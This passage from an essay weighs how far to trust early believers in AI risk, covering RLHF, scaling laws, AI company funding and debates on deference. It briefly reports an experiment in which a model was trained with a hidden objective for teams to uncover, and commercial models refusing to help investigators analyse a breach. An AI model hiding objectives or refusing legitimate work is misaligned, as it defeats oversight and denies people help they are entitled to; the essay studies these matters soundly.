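The most serious criticism of the early believers' choices is that they helped build what they feared. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that activists who want to slow AI down "have only accelerated AI development in the past". In Landau-Taylor's account, they inspired people to found OpenAI and other leading companies by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful. henryaj makes a more specific accusation, based on a training method, a discovery about scale and the founding of Anthropic, each of which needs to be checked separately.

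The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees two answers from a model and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The first model then learns to give answers that the second one rates highly. Developers use this method to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant meant to be helpful.

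According to henryaj, Christiano and Amodei "co-invented" RLHF as an alignment technique, which is roughly right. They and Shane Legg co-wrote a 2017 paper with other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. However, academics had already trained simpler systems on human feedback in the 2000s. The claim that, without RLHF, language models only parrot their training text is too strong, because developers can also train them on conversations people have written as examples.

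In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI. He had always expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble, since human judges may miss flaws in a very capable system's answers. He wanted to study ways of helping the judges, such as having two AI systems debate each other, but thought nobody could make much progress on that without first building the basic version. He also thought few people would take a hypothetical flaw seriously until somebody had seen it in a working system. He argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway, especially as it became more profitable. He guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI during those years, though not among the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

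Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, strongly disagreed. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3, which few people outside the field used, and ChatGPT, which started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also pointed out that no other company focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same staff as OpenAI. DeepMind had described a chatbot trained with RLHF two months before ChatGPT came out, but Geoffrey Irving, who worked on it, had earlier led OpenAI's work on the method, so that isn't an independent case either.

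Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they first seemed to. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka put the delay at eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought much of the extra money was aimed directly at human-level AI. He later argued that companies had no good substitute for RLHF, citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved too erratically, in his view, to be commercially viable. That argument relied on Gwern's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF.

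Whether a few weeks matter depends on what people would have done with them. Suppose one more year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point (an invented figure). Sixteen weeks would then lower it by about 0.3 points, and one week by about 0.02. Even if RLHF was entirely responsible for ChatGPT, it would have been a good idea if it lowered the risk by more than 0.3 points. Nobody has measured whether it lowered the risk, or by how much.

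Christiano's admissions about his own plans are more useful for judging early believers than the argument over weeks. He had expected to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of the next stage by the end of that year. Both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic. He had also expected debate and similar methods to start working on models roughly 100 times smaller than they needed. He conceded that this supported the best argument against his work having had much effect, that researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that worked on small models. Christiano saw the alignment problem years before most of his profession and had the technical skill to work on it, but he badly misjudged how his own remedy would develop.

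### Scale, money and the companies

In January 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Amodei reported scaling laws, formulas that describe how a language model's error in predicting text falls steadily as its developers increase its size, training data and computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by about a tenth. A company could therefore estimate what a very expensive model would achieve before paying for it, which is why henryaj thinks the discovery took much of the risk out of huge investments.

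Early believers did not make this discovery alone, since researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar regularities in 2017. Somebody would very probably have worked out the rest. Amodei's willingness to act on the formulas seems to have mattered more. henryaj cites the journalist Karen Hao's account, in which Amodei wanted to train the next model on all 10,000 chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. Many of his colleagues doubted that this would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually. The result was GPT-3, which had 175 billion adjustable parameters.

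henryaj doubts that anybody else was spending millions of dollars on training runs, or wanted to. But Google had released a language model with 11 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, three months before OpenAI described GPT-3. Other companies were therefore moving the same way, though GPT-3 was ten times larger than anything they had shown. Amodei probably brought very large models forward by somewhere between several months and a couple of years. It is much less likely that nobody would have built them without him.

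The third item is the founding of Anthropic, which henryaj notes had a private preview of its assistant, Claude, before ChatGPT came out. The preview is weak evidence that Anthropic started the race, because Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But since then it has competed at the frontier as hard as any other company.

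Early believers in AI risk also funded AI companies they did not run. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, quoted in a LessWrong discussion, gives three examples. Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, the most important donor in the rationalist community, was another early investor in DeepMind. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. That was little compared with the $1 billion Microsoft invested two years later, but the DeepMind investments are harder to dismiss, because when the company was founded in 2010, very few investors would have backed a company whose stated aim was general intelligence.

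Open Philanthropy planned to gain influence over OpenAI's safety, and Karnofsky joined the board as part of the arrangement. He had left by November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to resign. An Effective Altruism Forum commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* called this a "terribly executed attempt" and blamed the poor decisions of AI safety leaders. The board said Altman had not been candid with it, so this was not clearly a decision about safety. But the directors evidently misjudged how the employees and Microsoft would react, and controlling a company through its board requires that kind of judgment more than foresight about AI.

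Defenders argue that somebody would have led the field anyway. One commenter thought that having OpenAI and DeepMind in the lead was far better than he had expected ten years earlier, when he feared that advanced AI would come from finance or from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI has relied heavily on Microsoft's money. It still has some force, since OpenAI and DeepMind both had staff who worried about alignment when most of the industry did not.

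Early believers probably sped up AI development, more by founding and funding companies than through any technical discovery. Whether this made catastrophe more likely depends on who would have led instead and how careful they would have been. Landau-Taylor's "only" goes too far, because it leaves out whatever the same people did to make AI safer.

### Szilard's two plans

henryaj compares the early believers with the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1933 realised that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy. He spent years looking for an element that would sustain one and tried the wrong ones. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret for him, to say that it no longer needed to. German chemists discovered the fission of uranium, which made the idea practical, in the same month.

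Szilard's first plan, early in 1939, was to persuade other physicists not to publish their results, for fear that Germany would use them. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and reported in April that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Within days, two German scientists alerted their country's War Office. From 1940 American physicists did withhold sensitive papers, including measurements showing that very pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German researchers concluded that graphite was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water, so the secrecy may have slowed them down once physicists kept to it.

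His second plan was to build the bomb first. In August 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on such a weapon. The American project succeeded, and the German one never produced even a working reactor. By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered, and Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had refused publicly stated surrender terms, but Truman probably never read it.

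Szilard saw the danger of atomic weapons before almost anyone, and his technical work was excellent. He was worse at predicting what other people would do. His first plan, to keep fission research secret, failed because one laboratory kept publishing. His second, to have the United States build the bomb before Germany, gave the weapon to a government that no longer needed his advice. His fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, though it turned out to be exaggerated.

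henryaj suggests that the early believers in AI should have begun with secrecy too. It would probably have worked even less well for them. Baidu had already published the main pattern, the transformer was public, and researchers in many countries and companies shared their results as a matter of course. Szilard's second plan is the closer parallel. Some people at American companies justify moving fast by pointing to China, and henryaj thinks this may simply have started a race. By the summer of 2026, the blogger notes, a Chinese laboratory had released a freely available model said to be nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at a fraction of the price.

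Semmelweis and Szilard are only two cases, and people remember both men because they were right about something important. Their cases can show that a person may foresee a problem without having a good remedy for it, but not how often this happens.

### Whether the safety field changed anything

A reader commenting on Matthews's essay in 2026 accepted that the people worried about AI had been right about its pace, but thought they had hardly affected its course and doubted that they had made it safer. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already spread the idea of dangerous superintelligence. MIRI had been operating for 25 years and Redwood Research for five, and the reader couldn't name a breakthrough by either. The reader also thought companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers do not want a black box.

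Someone else answered with a list that included government institutes that test AI systems, independent evaluators such as METR, training programmes that bring talented people into the field, and Redwood's research on control, which aims to make AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned. Another reader objected that these were all intermediate steps, and that listing them doesn't show that they reduce the risk or that nobody else would have taken them. The list's author replied that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

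The break-in at Hugging Face a few months later supports the defenders' case a little, because an industry without a safety movement probably would not have had outside investigators ready to study it. But METR and Redwood did not prevent the break-in, and outside investigators are most useful when a company acts on what they find. Safety measures also hindered Hugging Face's own staff. When they asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish the investigators from attackers. henryaj reports that the staff used a freely available model, GLM 5.2, instead.

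The commenters had a more concrete dispute about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The sceptic suspected that the successful teams had only searched the files for the instructions that caused the behaviour. Another commenter replied that the teams with access to an interpretability tool had used it, while a team without it had searched the data, and that the training data were not a list of instructions. Both had a point. The tool helped, but the teams knew there was something to find, and they had access that outsiders rarely get.

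One commenter tried to test whether commercial incentives explain interpretability research by counting citations to recent papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI, and all three had far more than everyone else. If customers' dislike of black boxes were enough to explain the research, other companies ought to be doing about as much of it. The count came from a quick search and the companies differ in size and wealth, so this is only weak evidence that people worried about safety made a difference.

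The reply "someone else would have done it" has to apply to good and bad effects alike. If a defender says that other companies would have invented RLHF and built large models anyway, they should also concede that those companies would have done some of the safety research. A critic who says that interpretability would have appeared anyway can't blame early believers for the whole AI race. The effects that wouldn't have happened otherwise, good or bad, are probably those that depended on a few unusual people, such as the early funding of DeepMind and the creation of groups like METR long before governments or customers asked for them.

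### Disagreement about the remedy

Early believers disagree about what to do now at least as much as they disagree about the risk. The table lists five remedies, each with a person or group that has backed it and an assumption it depends on.

| Remedy | Backed by | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development by international agreement | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Governments can agree on a ban and enforce it |
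| Slow the pace | Amodei, in September 2026 | Competitors will slow down too and use the time well |
| Build it carefully | Anthropic's founders | A careful company at the front makes the others safer |
| Regulate | Demis Hassabis, with a body to vet new models | The tests can detect danger and companies will submit to them |
| Make people more intelligent first | Vinge in 1993, and some LessWrong users today | Smarter people will improve safety faster than they improve AI |

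Most of the assumptions concern politics and competition more than computer science. Aschenbrenner's political forecasts mostly failed while his technical ones held up, which is some reason to expect early believers to be weaker on politics and competition. People can also change their minds about the remedy. In *What Dario Amodei Misses in The Adolescence*, Shapira and a guest criticised Amodei for dismissing a pause in his essay on the dangers of AI. Later in 2026, Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development. He may have learned something in between, but anyone who had deferred to him on the remedy would have had to change position too.

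In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, three users accepted that advanced AI was dangerous but disagreed about how hard the problem would be to solve. One had grown pessimistic about solving the technical problems even with 100 years of work, and so had come to care much more about raising human intelligence. Another answered that smarter people would probably speed up AI faster than they made it safe. A third thought that the past ten years of research had put the field on course to solve the problem within a century, if the rest of technology stood still.

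Professionals in the field do not agree either. Those interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) hoped for technical solutions, a stronger safety culture among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. Their views on what mistakes their movement had made differed widely, though relying too much on theoretical argument was among the most common answers.

Having been early can't settle these disputes, because early believers support every position in the table. Someone choosing between a halt and careful building has to look at the evidence for each option's assumption in the third column. For a halt, that might be how well past arms control treaties worked. For careful building, it might be whether other companies copied Anthropic's safety policies, and whether they kept to them when competition increased.

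### Influence and reliability

In his essay, Matthews cites the careers of several people he met in 2015 as a reason to trust their community. Chris Olah more or less founded the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, and later co-founded Anthropic. Askell shaped Claude's personality, and Shlegeris founded Redwood. Matthews writes that they personally bet heavily on the importance of AI and that the bet succeeded beyond anything he had imagined.

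Garfinkel devised a thought experiment that separates this kind of success from reliability. Suppose Yudkowsky had written everything he has written but published none of it, and a freak magnetic storm had implanted the same ideas in the brains of his would-be readers. Yudkowsky would have had no effect on the world, but his beliefs would be just as accurate as they are now, so he would deserve just as much deference. Garfinkel thought that Yudkowsky had probably had a very positive effect and that people should applaud him for it, but he didn't think this gave anyone much additional reason to adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities.

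The same test applies to the careers. If Shlegeris had held the same opinions about AI but stayed at PayPal, where he was a programmer in 2015, and Askell had gone on to teach philosophy, they would have been just as right about AI's importance. An engineer who thought the whole subject was hype could have joined a small AI company for the salary in 2016 and become one of the most powerful people in the industry without any foresight about AI.

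A career can still be evidence of sincerity or skill. Someone who gives up a comfortable job for an unpopular idea probably believes it. Olah's work also shows that he is skilled at understanding neural networks, but it is much weaker evidence of good judgment about whether Anthropic should exist or how governments should regulate it.

Some readers of Matthews's essay took the argument from influence further. One pointed out that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the reader estimated at about $37.8 billion, and that much of it might go to causes such as global health. If so, the early interest in AI would have done enormous good, but the size of the donations isn't evidence about the chance of extinction. Another reader noted that Askell was the lead author of a long document setting out Claude's character, which acknowledges deep uncertainty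 about whether Claude might have some kind of consciousness. This reader thought Matthews's trust should extend to the people who take that possibility seriously. They may be right to do so, but Askell's authority over the document doesn't make Claude any more likely to be conscious.

Garfinkel's test also rules out an unfair inference about early believers. If Amodei's work on scaling made the world more dangerous, that alone is no reason to doubt his forecasts, just as a physicist's calculations are no less accurate because a government used them to build a bomb. An outcome bears on reliability only when it differs from what the person expected. Christiano's 2.5-fold error counts because he had a schedule and missed it. For the decisions to found Anthropic or to fund OpenAI, the useful evidence would be what the people involved wrote at the time about how competitors would respond and how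 far the company could be trusted to hold back. Comparing those expectations with what followed would directly test their judgment of remedies, whereas the date they first worried about AI does not.

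## How much weight to give early believers

A reader can hear early believers out or move her own probabilities toward theirs. She can also follow their advice without working out what she believes, for instance by supporting a ban on new models. That leaves the whole decision to them, including questions that have little to do with AI, such as whether governments would keep to a treaty.

### Earning a hearing

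The best-known defence of reading people with mixed records is *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (Alexander, 2019). Alexander imagines a black box that produces a scientific hypothesis at the press of a button. Half the hypotheses are false and half are as important as relativity. The box would be the most valuable object in the world, and he guesses that it still would be if only 1% of the hypotheses were true, because people could test them and discard the false ones. The chemist Linus Pauling thought vitamin C cured everything, and Isaac Newton looked for hidden codes in the Bible. Physicists took up Newton's theory of gravity without wasting time on his codes. Alexander concludes that a thinker with one good original idea deserves a hearing, however many bad ideas they also have.

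Early believers' claim that AI would matter enormously was unusual, unpopular and correct, so by Alexander's standard their next claim deserves a hearing too. Yudkowsky should get a hearing despite his failed predictions about nanotechnology.

Having been early about AI risk doesn't make someone's next claim probably true. Suppose a box generates hypotheses about how to treat cancer, and 1% of them are true. The box would be extremely valuable, but anyone who believed each hypothesis before testing it would be wrong 99% of the time. A source can be worth hearing if its best ideas are good and easy to check, but whether to believe it before checking depends on how often it is right. Claims about extinction are much harder to check than cancer drugs, which researchers can try on rats. Researchers can test some steps of the argument for extinction risk, such as whether today's models pursue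 goals their makers didn't intend, but they can't test the conclusion.

Alexander sets similar limits himself. He writes that if someone has had 99 stupid ideas, a reader should suspect a hidden flaw in the hundredth, even if it looks good. He also advises people who doubt they can spot errors to read someone who reliably represents the conventional wisdom. Many people tempted to defer about AI have that doubt, since anyone confident of judging the arguments has less need to defer.

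Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, had used the same argument to persuade people to keep listening to an acquaintance who had original ideas but also made some obviously bad arguments, and she came to regret it. In a comment on the essay, she explained that a community has to decide whose agreement counts before it treats a claim as settled, and that ridiculing bad reasoning helps it decide. She added that a manipulative person can disrupt a listener's thinking for years, and that people who warn one another will notice this more reliably than each would alone. Alexander mostly agreed, since he had been thinking of books and accepted that charisma is more powerful in person. An early believer's essays therefore deserve more patience than their invitations to join a project.

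### Garfinkel, Ngo and Shah on weights

In June 2022, Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* prompted an argument between him, Ngo and Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher at DeepMind, about whether to adopt early believers' probabilities. Garfinkel was responding to an essay by Yudkowsky that had alarmed many readers. He thought the essay contained few substantial arguments, and inferred that readers were reacting to who had written it. He feared that exaggerated estimates would lead people to neglect other risks, make them anxious and make the whole community look like a cult.

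Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's failed predictions offset his long experience, so his estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other smart person who had spent a lot of time thinking about AI risk. After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had barely defended weighing the two this way. He said he should either have argued for it properly or offered his examples only as evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

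Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident and that nobody should adopt his literal figures, but he wanted readers to correct the figures and then give the corrected view a great deal of weight. He argued that cautious researchers might be better calibrated, but that readers need a coherent set of beliefs about how AI will develop and what would help, and very few people have produced one. He also thought Garfinkel's method would favour the wrong people. Someone who reports only their own conclusions will look more extreme than someone who first adjusts them toward everybody else's. If readers trust the second person more, they will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring.

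Some invented figures show how far apart Garfinkel and Ngo were. Suppose Yudkowsky puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and 19 other informed people each put it at 10%. A reader takes a weighted average of these estimates, with weights that add up to 100%.

| How the reader treats Yudkowsky's 99% | Resulting chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| As one opinion among 20, which is close to Garfinkel's advice | 14% |
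| Halves it, then gives it 30% of the weight, as Ngo suggests | 22% |
| Leaves it unchanged and gives it 30% of the weight | 37% |
| Adopts it outright | 99% |

Garfinkel and Ngo end up only eight points apart, and both are far from the people Garfinkel was worried about. The method of averaging matters about as much as their disagreement. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives extreme opinions more influence and would raise the 37% to 46%.

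Ngo doubted that differences of this size would change many decisions. His example was a proposed organisation whose value depended mainly on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few key claims. He supposed that Yudkowsky considered them 90% likely and that he himself considered them 10% likely. A donor who gives Yudkowsky no special weight, and assumes for simplicity that every other researcher agrees with Ngo, will put the chance at 0.1. A donor who follows Ngo's recipe halves the 90%, gives the result a weight of 0.3 and gives the remaining 0.7 to the 10%:

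0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

The organisation is worth about twice as much to the second donor. Ngo thought that in a field as uncertain as AI alignment, a factor of two should rarely change a donor's decision from yes to no.

Shah thought Ngo's method was a terrible way to calculate value. Suppose one person thinks there is a 70% chance that the supporters of deworming programmes are right, and another thinks 50%. By this method, they could disagree about the value of deworming by at most a factor of 1.4. But if the supporters are right, the benefit may be enormous or modest, and a donor also has to compare it with what the same money would do elsewhere. Shah wanted to compare pairs of actions, and he thought deferring to Yudkowsky could change those comparisons by orders of magnitude.

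Shah's clearest example was biosecurity work to prevent engineered pandemics that could end humanity. He used a 99.99% chance that AI kills everyone, a figure he had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's. At that probability, preventing the pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone anyway in the rest. Shah's own estimate was below 50%, which reduces the value of the same work by less than half. The work is therefore worth at least 5,000 times more on his estimate than on the 99.99% figure, which matters a great deal to a funder deciding whether to move nearly all its biosecurity money into AI.

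Ngo objected that Shah had borrowed Yudkowsky's view of how important AI was without his view of how little money could do about it. The objection is fair, but it would leave the balance between the two causes unchanged only if Yudkowsky also thought that money spent on AI does thousands of times less good than Shah thinks it does.

Giving Yudkowsky's view only part of the weight shrinks the effect much more. Suppose a donor gives 30% of the weight to his 99.99% chance of catastrophe and 70% to an estimate of 10%. Her combined estimate is 37%, so biosecurity keeps 63% of its value. It would have kept 90% if she had ignored Yudkowsky, so the difference is a factor of 1.4. Even if she gave him 99% of the weight, biosecurity's value would fall only by a factor of about 100. Shah's factor of 5,000 applies to people who adopt the 99.99% figure outright.

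When an early believer says that something is enormously valuable, however, giving their view even a small weight can greatly raise its estimated value. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky thought he could cut the risk by perhaps ten percentage points if he could work more effectively, and that everyone else in the field, fully funded, could cut it by no more than 0.01 points. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much. Suppose other researchers would say 0.05 points for helping Yudkowsky and one point for funding the rest of the field. A donor who gives Yudkowsky's estimates 30% of the weight will value helping him at 3.0 points and funding everyone else at 0.7. If she gives them 5%, the figures are 0.55 and 0.95, and she should fund everyone else. So Shah was right that the choice of weights can reverse a decision. This is most likely when an early believer claims that a project they run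 or favour is far better than the alternatives.

Shah and Ngo were also partly thinking about people in different jobs. Shah accepted that for a researcher looking for new ideas, deference is mostly about which arguments to take seriously. Funders and career advisers have to act now, so the numbers matter to them. Most people who ask how far to trust early believers are in a position more like a funder's than a researcher's.

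### Deferring to advice

A few weeks later Ngo published a fuller account of deference, *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), which concerns the third response, following people's advice. He argues that someone who can't merge several worldviews into one should work out what each worldview recommends and combine the recommendations, rather than average the probabilities. He compares this to a parliament in which each worldview gets votes in proportion to how useful its advice has been, and uses them on the decisions that matter most to it.

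His main reason is that averaging probabilities one question at a time can produce a conclusion that nobody holds. His example is someone deciding whether to apply to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Under one worldview she would probably get in and regret it, and under the other she would probably be rejected but would be happy there if admitted. Neither view justifies much effort on the application. Suppose the first gives a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy there, and the second gives the reverse. Each then implies a 9% chance that she gets in and is happy. Averaging the answers separately gives 50% for each question, and so 25% for both together. The same thing could happen to a reader who averages two early believers, one who thinks a treaty to halt AI is achievable but useless and one who thinks it would work but is unachievable.

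Ngo also separates accuracy from useful advice. Someone who never believes extreme claims will nearly always be right, but could do more harm than good if they are wrong about the one extreme claim that mattered. An overconfident worldview may lead to the same actions as a well-calibrated version of it. Someone who gives a technical problem a 90% chance of being solved within ten years and someone who gives it 50% will probably both want to work on it. Ngo therefore cares more about whether predictions were novel and pointed in the right direction than about whether the stated probabilities were accurate. This standard favors early believers more than any other in the debate, because predicting in 2007 that AI would matter enormously was novel and pointed in the right direction.

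Ngo's standard works less well when following the advice requires large sacrifices. A voter might support a ten-year halt in AI development only if she thought the chance of catastrophe without it was above 20%. She would support the halt at 30% and oppose it at 15%, so advice that overstated the risk by a factor of two could reverse her decision. Working on AI safety makes sense at either figure, so calibration matters more for political advice about AI than for choosing research projects.

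Compromise is also harder in politics. Ngo points out that real choices usually offer more options than left or right, and that two worldviews can divide a budget. If each gets half the money, its supporters can fund what they care about most first, so they get more than half of what they want. That works for a foundation, but a government can't give 30% of a decision to people who demand a complete halt, unless they would accept something milder.

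Ngo acknowledges that advice is harder to score than predictions. A person may get advice from a worldview about a dozen areas of life but enter only one of them, whereas anyone can later check the worldview's predictions about all twelve. In practice, he expects people to use predictions as a proxy for the quality of advice, which brings him partway back to Garfinkel's position.

One commenter rejected Ngo's whole approach on the grounds that most worldviews are local. They make strong predictions about a few things and none about everything else, so a reader can often use each one only for the things it predicts. Ngo replied that his proposal sounded more extreme than it was because he had focused on the case in which people can hardly resolve their disagreements at all. The commenter's point applies well to the early believers, because most of them had a firm view on how important AI would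 become and much vaguer views on treaties, company strategy and how governments would react. Readers can therefore give more weight to their view of AI's importance than to their views on the other questions.

### Pioneers and latecomers

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks a more general question about how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other when she can't judge the subject herself. He defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs about a subject than the vast majority of people and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. An expert must also know a substantial amount, so someone who avoids a few common errors when almost everyone is badly mistaken is still not an expert. In 2007 nearly everyone underestimated AI, so a person could be ahead of them on that one point and still know very little about AI.

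Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

1. the arguments the experts give, including how well each answers the other
2. whether other experts agree
3. how people who can judge expertise rate each of them, including through degrees and other credentials
4. interests and biases that might distort their views
5. their track records

The Parliament of Australia's guide for policy makers, *Expertise and public policy*, lists five similar questions. It calls the skill of answering them "social expertise", the everyday judgment people use to decide whom to believe when they can't judge the claims themselves.

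Suppose Nora has written about AI risk since 2005. Tom, a machine learning researcher, took up the subject in 2021 and now knows it as well as she does. They disagree about how likely catastrophe is, and a layperson has to choose between them.

Neither Nora nor Tom has a built-in advantage in arguments. Nora may have invented some of them, but Tom can use them too, and he came to them after critics had spent years finding the weak steps. Even a layperson who can't follow the technical details can often notice when one of them answers an objection and the other changes the subject.

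More people will probably agree with Nora than with Tom, though many of them learned the subject from her. Goldman warns that a follower's agreement adds no evidence if the follower would have repeated whatever the leader said. Several people who reached Tom's view independently could therefore be stronger evidence than a hundred of Nora's readers.

Tom probably has better credentials, because universities taught machine learning long before anybody offered a degree in AI risk. His credentials show that he understands how the systems work, which is only part of what he needs to answer the question.

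Both have interests that could bias their judgment. Nora has spent twenty years on one idea and would find it painful to learn that the danger was small. Garfinkel warned of this attachment in pioneers. Tom may work for an AI company and own shares in it, which would give him a reason to hope she is wrong.

Nora's early start matters directly only because it gives her a longer track record, which may help the layperson more than it helps Nora. Twenty years of writing contain many claims that anyone can now check, including claims about neural networks that a layperson couldn't have judged in 2005. A good record would be a strong reason to prefer Nora, but a record full of missed dates would be a reason to prefer Tom, even though he has had less time to make mistakes. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast about nanotechnology seemed especially relevant to Garfinkel because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's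 later view of AI, in that both times he was confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

If the record is too short to settle much, a layperson can look at how each of them reached their conclusions. *Evaluating expertise*, an online essay, calls this a "clear box" method, as opposed to a "black box" method that considers only past accuracy. Knowing how someone reasoned also helps to show whether their skill will carry over to other questions. If Nora based her early writing on the growth of computing power, her method should still work for forecasting the pace of AI, but it has no obvious bearing on whether governments can enforce a ban.

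The layperson should also ask whether Tom once disagreed with Nora. If he did, his change of mind is some evidence of openness, as Garfinkel said of Karnofsky's. Suppose that, as language models improved, 60% of open-minded sceptics came to take AI risk seriously, compared with 20% of stubborn ones. Tom's conversion would triple the odds that he is open-minded. But a later conversion is weaker evidence, because by 2026 worrying about AI had become respectable, and someone who simply follows opinion would have converted too. If 50% of stubborn sceptics did, Tom's conversion would raise the odds by only a fifth. Karnofsky's conversion in the mid-2010s is therefore better evidence of openness than a similar one ten years later.

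Tom's earlier scepticism was also a mistake, but it counts little against his judgment, because most people with good judgment probably missed AI risk too. Nora can show openness in other ways, such as publicly dropping a belief she had built her career on or lowering a probability after an argument failed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* applies this test to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel, who hadn't read all of Yudkowsky's work, found that Yudkowsky had written about his early mistakes, but mostly to explain why he had taken so long to worry about alignment. Yudkowsky had apparently not discussed why several of his confident predictions failed.

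Philosophers have objected that novices lack some of the expertise they need to use Goldman's tests for choosing between experts properly. For example, a novice has to know who taught whom to tell whether an expert's allies reached their views independently. The objection is right about hard cases, but the tests still rule out some bad choices. A layperson needs no technical knowledge to find out that someone has predicted the end of the world three times or has never published a forecast with a date.

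### The four questions a reader might ask

Early believers' views are relevant to several questions, and each question needs different evidence. Suppose a grant-maker is reading the recommendations of someone who warned about AI in 2007. The claims in the table are invented.

| Question | The early believer's claim | What having been early adds | What the grant-maker should use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
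| How fast will AI improve? | The length of task that AI can complete will double every four months next year. | A reason to look up the person's other forecasts, but little beyond what the current trend already suggests. | The person's dated forecasts, scored against a simple trend line and against other forecasters who answered the same questions. |
| How likely is catastrophe? | 60% by 2050. | A reason to read the argument, but almost no help in choosing between 6% and 60%. | The weakest step in the argument and any experiments that test it, then the range of estimates among informed people, including former sceptics who changed their minds for their own reasons. |
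| Which research is best? | Fund a neglected method for detecting deception in AI systems. | More than for the other questions. The person has found a neglected idea before, and a small grant can test this one cheaply. | The results of the small grant, whether other researchers can reproduce them, and whether the person's earlier projects worked roughly as planned. |
| Which policy is best? | Support an international halt to AI development. | Almost nothing in favour of a halt, since people who were just as early prefer other policies. | How well comparable treaties have worked, what experienced negotiators think, and what a halt would cost if the danger turned out to be small. |
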